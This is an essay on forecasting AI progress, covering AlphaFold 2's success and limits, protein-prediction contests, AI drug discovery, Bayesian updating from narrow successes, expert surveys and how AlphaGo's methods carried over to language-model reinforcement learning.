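Others had also collected most of the protein sequences that AlphaFold 2 used. The team built one of its databases for AlphaFold 2 from 2.2 billion of these existing sequences, many from microbes in soil and seawater. When Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the proteins from the 2020 contest without this database and a similar one, the average score fell by 6.1 points. Most predictions hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points.

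AlphaZero used the rules of Go to generate its own 21 million training games. Determining that many protein structures, at $70,000 each, would cost about $1.5 trillion. Biologists can simulate proteins by calculating the forces between atoms, but these simulations were too slow and too inaccurate even for medium-sized proteins.

DeepMind made up for this in two ways. It built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network so it could learn more from each structure, whereas its Go programs had needed less and less knowledge of the game. It also had a trained AlphaFold predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and measured structures. This resembles self-play, except that nothing outside the network checked the predictions, so a confident mistake went into the training data as if it were correct. Jumper and colleagues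 found that this step improved accuracy considerably, though the network also reached high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone.

### Hard in theory, learnable in nature

AlphaFold 2 predicts the structure of a typical protein in about a minute, even though Hassabis estimates that an average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Computer scientists have also proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard in simplified models of proteins, so a fast method for every possible sequence would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

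Yudkowsky has argued that this success was predictable. Natural proteins fold reliably, and evolution has kept producing new ones that do, so the relation between a protein's sequence and its shape must be regular enough for a neural network to learn.

Evolution's success is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Evolution ran for billions of years across vast numbers of organisms at once, and selection removed the failures. A search that long could find foldable proteins even if they were rare and followed no simple pattern, so its success puts no limit on the computation a program might need. The narrow range of proteins that evolution produced better explains AlphaFold 2's success. Natural proteins are a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, reuse a few thousand basic folds, and often have relatives in public databases. AlphaFold 2 had to learn only that fraction, and it had many examples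 to learn from. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases anyone could construct, and there was no selection pressure to keep proteins like those.

Yudkowsky could answer that a single protein folds itself, often within seconds, and doesn't need billions of years. But a fast physical process may still take a lot of computation to simulate, and decades of attempts to simulate folding had gone badly.

If AlphaFold 2 learned patterns in natural proteins rather than the physics of folding, it should do worse on sequences that evolution didn't select. George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tested this in 2026. According to Technology Networks' *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction*, he found that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program gave implausible structures for altered sequences, and that every tool he tested overestimated its accuracy. AlphaFold 2's confidence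 score works well on natural proteins but is evidently less reliable on altered ones. The Go program KataGo failed in a similar way on rings of stones that ordinary games rarely produce.

Biologists mostly care about the proteins that exist, so some critics go too far when they conclude that nobody has solved the real problem. For a forecaster, it matters much more whether a large record of solved cases exists than whether the general problem has been proved hard.

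All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Experts on natural proteins, who weren't thinking about worst cases, had also expected a long wait. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi predicted a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and privately he didn't expect scores above 90 until the late 2020s. He says he might have called that accuracy impossible without simulating the physics. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80.

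The archive, the sequences and the contest were all public when he made those forecasts. He knew them as well as anyone, and he was still wrong by most of a decade. People who now attribute the success to the problem's favourable structure should therefore be careful about declaring that some other problem lacks it. AlQuraishi draws the narrower conclusion that nobody knew before AlphaFold 2 whether a solution was a year or a century away, and that most of the neighbouring problems became engineering problems afterwards.

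### Where the leftovers stand

That last judgement was partly right. Predictions of complexes, meaning several chains bound together, improved hugely in the 2022 contest. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the 2024 contest, reports that progress had slowed by then. The slowdown was good news only for single chains, where most predictions were already about as close to the measurements as the measurements' own errors allow.

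AlphaFold 2 has little to compare when a protein has few known relatives. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, though adding sequences beyond 100 helps little. Predicting how an antibody binds to another molecule is hard for a related reason. The two have not evolved together over many species, so there are no matching mutations to show where they touch. In 2024, even the best group did poorly on three of the eight antibody targets.

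Many proteins also switch between shapes, and many stretches of protein have no settled shape, but AlphaFold 2 returns a single shape. Of ten targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one prediction of a previously unknown shape was accurate. For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, machine learning did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of data. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

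Drug designers need to know where a small molecule attaches to a protein and how tightly. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, predicts the structures proteins form with small molecules, DNA and RNA. The organisers ran it for comparison, and it beat every entrant at placing small molecules. Its median error was just over 1 Å, which is roughly the accuracy a chemist would want, so about half its answers were good enough. The test cases were fairly easy, because the proteins were well studied and the archive already held similar molecules.

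The entrants did much worse at predicting how tightly the molecules bind. The rank correlation between their predictions and the measurements was 0.42, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave them the measured structures and let them try again, but their predictions did not improve. So, at least on this test, even perfect structure prediction would not have helped predict binding strength, much as Wentworth had expected.

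Newer systems have narrowed some of these gaps. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, described its IsoDDE system in February 2026. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the small-molecule cases least like the training data and, without needing a measured structure, predicts binding strength better than physics-based methods. In November another company's model, NovaAtom-Lite, succeeded on 79% of antibody tests, against 47% for AlphaFold 3, according to DonanımHaber's *Yeni nesil ilaçların önünü açacak yapay zekâ*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models that match or beat specialised programs on most protein design tasks, although predicting a complete structure, AlphaFold's original task, remains a clear weakness.

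CASP chose the categories for its 2026 contest from areas where machine learning had yet to deliver, among them antibodies, small molecules, RNA and shape-changing proteins. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) say that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. The rankings only compare entrants with each other, so they don't show whether antibody predictions are now close to experimental accuracy.

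### From structures to medicines

Having structures for nearly every protein is valuable in itself. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that before AlphaFold 2, measured structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million free predictions. In 2026 a collaboration added almost two million confident predictions of protein complexes, according to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*.

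Medicines have come more slowly. AlQuraishi warned in 2020 that even if structures became quick and routine to obtain, drug discovery would change little in the short term, because most of the cost comes later, when companies find out what a molecule does in a living body. The record of Isomorphic, which started in 2021, fits that warning. Hassabis first promised human trials by the end of 2025, then in January 2026 moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still describing its first drugs as on their way to trials when it announced $5 billion of new funding on November 17.

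Other companies have got further. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-designed drugs have passed the first phase of trials more often than traditional ones, but that the advantage may not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it failed in an early trial. As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, though people dispute how much AI contributed to its discovery.

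The tracker also lists the US drug regulator's typical success rates. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 33% pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder pass phase 3; both phases test whether the drug works. About 6% of the drugs that enter trials therefore pass all three phases. If AI prevented every phase 1 failure and changed nothing else, that figure would rise only to about 9%. Better molecules might raise the later rates too, but phase 3 alone takes one to four years. Since a new drug can take up to 15 years, the lack of approvals by 2026 is weak evidence that the tools don't help, though it is good evidence that help with one step does not quickly speed up the whole process.

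AlphaFold 2 solved the part of the problem that had a large archive of known structures and a trusted way to score predictions. The bottleneck then moved to protein binding, protein movement and effects in patients, where data are scarcer and tests are slower. AI research could be automated in a similar way, with AI taking over the tasks a computer can score quickly and the remaining tasks limiting the speed of research. The delay may be shorter, though, because most AI experiments run on computers and none requires years of following patients.

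## How much one narrow success should change a forecast

DeepMind picks problems that meet three criteria Hassabis and Manyika discuss: a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. AI is more likely to succeed on such problems no matter how far it is from doing research, so the famous successes are a biased sample.

DeepMind also looks for problems whose solution would open up whole branches of research. A problem's importance attracts money and talented people without making the problem easier, and this adds a second bias. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes feasible tasks from achieved ones. A task is feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but nobody achieves it until a laboratory chooses to work on it.

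What AI has achieved depends partly on what people have paid for. Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, may be an example. In 2016 machine-learning researchers expected AI to beat the best human players within about three years, sooner than any of 31 other milestones. The writer Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found in 2023 that it still hadn't happened. According to *Atari early*, the organisers of a contest for Angry Birds programs cited the forecast as pressure to do better. Perhaps the game is harder than it looks, or perhaps no rich laboratory cared enough to try.

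Selection can also happen after the results are known. Suppose laboratories attempt ten hard problems, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if automated research is near and a 10% chance if it is far off. Success on one problem that a forecaster named beforehand is twice as likely if automated research is near. But the chance that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is 89% if it is near and 65% if it is far off, a ratio of only 1.4. Someone who hears only about a success should therefore change their forecast much less. This problem mostly doesn't apply to Go and protein structure, because people had called both grand challenges long before DeepMind existed.

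### A worked example

How far a success should move a forecast depends on how much likelier it was if automated research is near than if it is far. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it enters the calculation like this:

P(near | success) / P(far | success) = P(near) / P(far) × P(success | near) / P(success | far)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster starts with a 25% chance that AI will soon automate open-ended research, which is odds of 1 to 3. AI then solves a problem with favourable structure. The forecaster thinks this success had a 90% chance of happening if automation is near and a 60% chance if it is far, so the odds are multiplied by 1.5. They become 1.5 to 3, which raises the forecast to 33%.

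Now suppose AI succeeds at a problem without that structure, and that such a success had a probability of 0.5 if automation is near and 0.05 if it is far. The ratio is 10, the odds become 10 to 3, and the forecast rises to 77%. Hassabis suggests some feats that might qualify. One is for a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 to arrive at general relativity. Another is for a system to invent a game as elegant as Go, which differs from playing Go well because nobody has a formula for elegance.

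The same numbers also fix what a failure should do:

| Starting from 25% | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with favourable structure | 33% | 8% |
| Problem without it | 77% | 15% |

With these numbers, the forecaster would have learned more from a failure at Go than from the success. The two forecasts in each row, weighted by how likely each result is, must average the original 25%. So a forecaster who says that no success at a game could bring the date closer must also say that no failure could push it back.

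AlphaFold was a second success. If it were independent of the first and equally informative, the forecast would rise again, to 43%. But the same laboratory chose both problems using similar criteria and used neural networks for both. Anyone who had watched AlphaGo should already have expected more from AI on problems of this kind, whether or not automated research was near. A figure between 33% and 43% is therefore easier to defend.

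### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued for years about whether a single AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world. When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, they disagreed about how strong it was as evidence on that question.

In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky stressed that Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human within about two years. A simpler design had been enough, and no program had needed to improve its own code. He had lost money betting against progress that fast. He granted that AlphaGo Zero was no general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. But he argued that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Hanson might now say that the wider world contains facts that are much harder to learn.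 If so, Yudkowsky wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the combination. Finding another good tool was therefore little evidence of how many were still missing.

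Hanson held to this view two years later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he accepted that AlphaGo was a bigger jump than steady progress would produce, but thought it was in line with the jumps of the previous 70 years of computing. He said a newcomer concludes from AlphaGo that human-level AI is almost here, while someone with long experience can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

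Commenters on Hanson's original reply raised some good objections. One was that earlier Go programs were the sort of complicated combination he described, and AlphaGo Zero played better with most of the parts removed. Another was that he had undercounted, because the same kind of neural network had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, making AlphaGo Zero at least the third case. A third commenter complained that if the missing ingredient is always more complex than whatever DeepMind has just built, we learn nothing from calling it complex.

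Hanson answered by comparing AI breakthroughs to terrorist attacks. A big attack is evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, and over a long period the two may cancel out. He is right that forecasters should likewise count the years without breakthroughs. This follows from the way successes and failures balance in the worked example.

The counting is easy to get wrong, though. In late 2018, *Thoughts on short timelines* put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2% because nothing comparable to AlphaGo had happened since March 2016. Less than three years without such a success was too little evidence for a figure that low, and OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2019.

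One commenter said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated would favour Yudkowsky's view. Language models have since provided much of that record, because OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mainly by enlarging a similar design and training it on more text. Yudkowsky was therefore closer to the truth about how far a simple design could go. But companies now add extra stages of training, search tools and a lot of ordinary software to their models, which partly supports Hanson. And the design that went furthest started by predicting text, which neither man's reading of AlphaGo Zero had suggested.

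### The first-step fallacy

An older objection is that a success like AlphaGo may not be a step towards general AI. In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success begins a continuous path to the goal. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) compares this to climbing a hill and concluding that one will reach the sky by carrying on.

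Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, notes that people greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as first steps toward general AI. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the recurring obstacle. She also explains why Go is a particularly misleading first step. DeepMind's researchers called it one of the most challenging domains, but that describes how hard it is for people. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades is much harder than Go for a machine, because it takes acting and a sense of what other people are thinking.

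Chess tested this inference directly. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, as Open Philanthropy (2016) recounts. Hanson recalls that researchers in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about thirty years later than Simon had predicted, and no machine that could do anything followed. So a computer can master a board game while automated research is still decades away. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to set the 0.6 in the worked example much lower.

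Language models are a harder test for the objection. Mitchell's three examples, in 2021, were Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. Later systems draw little on the first two, but GPT-3 led to ChatGPT in about two and a half years. By Alexander's account, ChatGPT met five of the researchers' milestones at once. These included answering open-ended questions and explaining a computer's choice of moves in a game, tasks where common sense should matter.

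AI can keep improving at a narrow task without getting closer to broad ability, whereas OpenAI's models kept gaining broader abilities as the company made them larger. Forecasters can look for this difference early by checking whether more of the same effort also brings improvement at tasks the designers never had in mind. GPT-3 already showed such improvement in 2020. By the end of 2017, AlphaGo Zero's method had shown it only for other board games.

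Mitchell's argument is also asymmetric. She opens with the self-driving cars that companies promised for 2020 and failed to deliver, and treats the failure as evidence that AI is harder than people think. That is reasonable, but then tasks that AI masters ahead of schedule have to count as evidence that it is easier than people think. Dreyfus avoided this problem by doubting that AI was possible at all, but on that view no result can count as progress, so no result can inform a forecast.

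A more modest form of the objection survives. In the comments on *Thoughts on short timelines*, one reader predicted that AI would gradually pass every narrow test that people could define, including many of the most impressive ones within a decade. Another didn't necessarily disagree, but thought the hard part was coordinating the separate skills, as a company executive has to. Both readers could have expected the same benchmark results, so those results would not have settled their disagreement.

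### When experts expected a longer wait

The best reply to the argument from favourable structure is that everyone who studied Go already knew its rules were exact and its winner clear. If experts took this into account and still expected a long wait, then their sense of difficulty was wrong, and they rely on the same sense when they say that open-ended research is far off. AlQuraishi's forecasts of protein prediction are the best example, because he knew the data and the contest as well as anyone.

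The evidence about Go is less clear-cut. Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (January 2016) said that most AI researchers had expected success at Go to take close to another decade. *June 2012*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a show of hands at a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary, whose guest list included 33 Turing Award winners. The moderator asked when computers would beat the best Go players. Only one person chose less than ten years, and the rest laughed. AlphaGo beat the European champion a little over three years later.

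Readers of the post found problems with the poll. Some in the audience seem to have taken "ten years" to mean "about ten years" and others "within ten years". Before the vote, the computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had told a story about overly optimistic forecasters. Few of those present worked on Go, and people who followed Go programs had less reason to be surprised. One reader noted that the programs had been improving by about one stone a year for decades, a stone being a free move given to the weaker player. In 2012 the best program was less than five stones behind the top professionals, so extending the trend would have had programs catching up around 2017, about a year later than they did.

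Surprise on its own doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Suppose a success had a 9% chance if automated research is near and a 6% chance if it is far. It would astonish everybody, but the ratio would still be 1.5 and the forecast would still go from 25% to 33%. Surprise matters because it casts doubt on the people who were surprised. Say there is a 30% chance that experts generally overestimate how hard problems are for AI. If they do, a success ten years early has a probability of 0.5, and otherwise 0.1. After one such success, the chance that they generally overestimate rises to 68%. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

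An early win at Go could mean that experts generally overestimate how hard problems are for AI, or that they overestimate only the difficulty of problems with favourable structure. The win fits both explanations equally well, so forecasters need a record that covers many kinds of task to tell them apart.

### What the surveys show

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began such a record in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months earlier, so they asked about a harder version of Go, in which the program may practise on only as many games as a top human has played. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games, and AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million.

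| Game milestone | Median wait from 2016 | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 3 years | 2019 | Not met by 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years | 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 years | 2022 | Not met by 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years | 2025 | Met in 2020, though some judges disagree |
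| Beat the best Go players with human-sized practice | 17.6 years | 2034 | Not met by 2023 |

These dates are less certain than they look. When Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers in a different way, the Atari date moved from 2025 to late 2033.

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of them by early 2023, and ten had happened. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made their forecasts less accurate. This counts against the idea that experts generally underestimate AI progress. AI moved faster than these researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

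Just after AlphaGo's win, researchers were too optimistic about games and too pessimistic about language. They may have drawn too narrow a lesson from it, expecting more wins of the same kind. But nobody ran a comparable survey before the match, so there is no way to tell whether AlphaGo changed their minds.

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were much worse. Alexander counts nine milestones that AI had met by the time he wrote, all of them earlier than the new respondents expected. The respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming that early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met milestones that the median respondent had put four to ten years away. AI had met some of the others before the survey took place. For example, it met the poker milestone in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected it in 2027.

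Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the problem's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If he is right, a success that comes before the surveyed date is often better evidence about how people answer surveys than about the problem.

In the surveys, researchers' forecast for human-level AI also hardly moved between 2016 and 2019, going from 2058 to 2060, even though the dates for 13 of the 18 narrow milestones that Zhang and colleagues compared moved closer. The date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, came forward by 29 years. Researchers who expected the milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect human-level AI early. Either they thought the milestones were almost no evidence about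 general ability, or they had never compared the two sets of forecasts.

ChatGPT had a different effect on forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the average milestone moved only one year closer, while the date by which respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Public excitement may explain part of that. But the pattern also matches the update recommended in the worked example, because one system had become useful at many tasks that have no agreed score, which should move a forecast more than another win at a game.

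The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked directly about AI research. Respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job in 10 to 13 years, but an AI researcher's job only in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. Their answers also varied greatly with the wording of the question. The same researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but expected the automation of every occupation to take 122 years. Later progress in language and mathematics is another reason to distrust the estimate for AI researchers. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants around 2050, while a Google model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by early 2026. To estimate how much earlier AI research will be automated than they expected, a forecaster needs evidence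 about the research itself.

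## What carries over from one problem to another

How much we can learn about automating AI research from a success at Go depends partly on whether anything from the work on Go helps with research. The trained program might carry over, or the method used to train it, or the people, tools and computing power behind the work.

### The trained program

A network trained on Go can't play chess, because it outputs a probability for each point of a Go board and has no output for a knight's move. It can transfer only to another size of Go board. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang says that training a network first on a 9 by 9 board teaches it to evaluate the end of a game with little compute, and that the same network can then continue training on the full board. He says AlphaGo Zero took roughly 30 hours to match a network trained on human games, and that starting on small boards removes much of that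 time.

Language models are different because the text they learn from covers chess, chemistry, contracts and nearly everything else people write about. A company can use the same network for all of these subjects. That leaves open whether improving the network in one subject also improves it in the others.

### People, chips and habits

Jang and Patel discussed whether DeepMind's work on games helped when it moved to language models. Jang assumes it did, since some of the experience researchers gained in coding, general research or project management while solving Go and StarCraft presumably helps them now. He thinks automated researchers could benefit in the same way by practising on problems that are quick to check before they attempt something like drug discovery.

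Patel wasn't convinced, because experience can also get in the way. He said that until about the time of Gemini 3, people blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to the older approach. Jang agreed that the question isn't settled. He suggested that what looked like a late start may have been a long investment in Google's TPU chips, which seemed of little use in the short term but proved useful later.

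We can't tell from DeepMind's history alone whether its work on games helped its later work, because nobody knows how it would have done without the games. OpenAI spent years on a game, Dota 2, and then led the field in language models, so work on games evidently doesn't prevent success with language. Chips are the clearest case of transfer, because they do the same kind of arithmetic for a Go network as for a language model.

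Jang's inference from people to machines is weaker. An engineer who leaves a Go project also has knowledge from outside it, including a sense of which problems matter. An AI system that practises on problems that can be scored quickly may learn only what the scores reward.

### Why AlphaGo's tree search didn't carry over directly

Researchers have tried both parts of AlphaGo Zero's method, tree search and learning from the final result, on language models. Tree search has been much harder to transfer.

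*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on training a model to reason, describes one failed experiment. The team had the model divide its answers into steps and, like AlphaGo, used a value network to guide a search over those steps. It then trained the model and the value network on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

One difficulty was that a language model has far more options at each step than a Go player. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from a list of around 100,000. There are about 130,000 ways to play the first two moves of a Go game, but about ten billion ways to choose two tokens. The team limited how far the search could branch at each point, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The value network was also hard to train, because it is often unclear whether a half-finished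 argument will succeed, whereas a Go position contains everything needed to judge who is ahead.

Jang adds that the visit counts guiding AlphaGo's search are little use with a language model, because it will almost never produce the same line of thought twice. He also suspects that AlphaGo's selection rule would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem. Patel's explanation is that AlphaGo's search can improve a move long before the game is over, whereas in most other reasoning nobody has a dependable way to improve the next step without solving the whole problem.

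Tree search may still prove useful for language models, and Jang thinks some form of it may return. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the training of a small model. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, a record for its size, and took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than simply training for longer. Language models also do something like a search on their own when they try an approach and go back after it fails.

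### How much a model learns from pass or fail

Without a tree search to correct each step, a language model in reinforcement learning gets feedback only on whether its whole answer was right. Patel, in *bits per sample*, uses bits to compare this with learning from a known answer. One bit is the information you get from the result of a fair coin toss.

Suppose a model has a probability p of giving the right answer. If it sees the right answer, it learns −log₂ p bits, so it learns more the less it expected that answer. If it only finds out whether its own attempt passed, it learns on average at most

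H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Patel's example is an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is". The model can correct itself at once if it is given the word "blue", but if it has to guess, it learns from nearly every guess only that one more word out of 100,000 is wrong.

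Each attempt also takes a lot of computation. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Even if pass and fail were equally likely, the result would provide only one bit of information per 12,000 tokens. Ordinary text provides about three bits per token, or about 36,000 times as much.

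The table helps explain why self-play worked so well. An opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near one half, where a result is most informative. A list of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model, so people have to choose problems of suitable difficulty.

Reinforcement learning works very well for language models, although on these figures it should hardly work. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, points out that large gains can appear within ten training steps. Beren argues that this is because most of the information in text, such as which of two synonyms an author chose, is irrelevant to the task, while the single bit about success concerns exactly what the trainers want. One piece of evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than rewarding it for success,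 although imitation supplies far more bits. Patel also accepts that the bits from reinforcement learning are unusually valuable.

But a few bits are enough only if the model needs to change very little. Beren argues that reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch, and that companies therefore first train it on text resembling the target task until it succeeds some of the time. Consistent with this, reinforcement learning improved three of DeepSeek's larger models but not two of its smaller ones. Another small model, which had already trained heavily on mathematics, did improve, so what a model knows beforehand seems to matter as well as its size.

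AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward. Its ability to learn without human examples has not carried over to language models, which have to learn from an enormous amount of human writing before the same kind of reward is useful.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

The method that did carry over is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in a cycle of four steps:

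1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks each answer, by comparing the final result with the known one or by running the model's code on a set of tests.
3. The program works out how each answer's reward, r, compares with the rest of the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in answers with a negative A less likely.

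Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (This leaves out DeepSeek's additional reward for using the correct format.) The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Each right answer has a larger effect because right answers are rarer. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

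During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. It had no worked solutions to copy, but it learned to write much longer answers in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches.

The verifier plays the same role as the final score in Go. Credit assignment is much less precise than in AlphaGo Zero, though, because training reinforces every token in a correct answer equally, including those in steps that didn't help.

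Wei generalises from results like these in what he calls verifier's law. It holds that the easier it is to check answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do that task, and that the two are proportional. He gives five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the score closely tracks the real quality of a solution;
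- the score can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly calls verifiability the most predictive feature to look at when judging what AI can learn to do.

Wei's main evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. He also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmarks include few tasks that are hard to check, and AI's success on them can't show how it would have done on such tasks. The law's word "proportional" is also too precise, since nobody has a scale for verifiability. And the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a defender could excuse any failure by calling the task impossible.

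Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The prediction is still useful, and developments in mathematics have supported it.

### Does it help with work that has no verifier?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was much better at mathematics than at ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's replies with those of another model, it won 24.7% of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built from the same starting network, won 70.0%. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, which probably lowered its score. DeepSeek then built DeepSeek-R1, which was also trained on examples of good conversation and rewarded for replies that pleased readers. R1 won 87.6%.

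That comparison doesn't show whether the mathematics training helped or harmed R1-Zero's replies, because the starting network has no score on the test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities*. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone. They trained two other copies to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. They then gave all of them four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

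The average score on these tests rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning, but fell to 29.0 and 21.1 with imitation. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the network's behaviour much more, including on words unrelated to mathematics, while reinforcement learning mainly affected words such as "but" and "so" that connect the steps of an argument.

This is good evidence that training on mathematics can help elsewhere, but more than half of the gain came from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The instruction-following score barely changed. All four tests have answers that a computer can score, so they don't show whether the training helps on tasks without such answers.

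Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Where and What to Reward*. They trained copies of a model with 4 billion adjustable numbers on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm and varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies learned from a verifier and others from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores a whole reply without being given the right answer.

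| Prompts and reward | Competition mathematics | Programming | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

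Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the model's chat score from 4.3 to 29.9, a large gain for training that contained no chat. But the model still scored far below the copy trained on chat. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did not close the gap either, scoring 30.3. The pattern was the same in a model twice the size.

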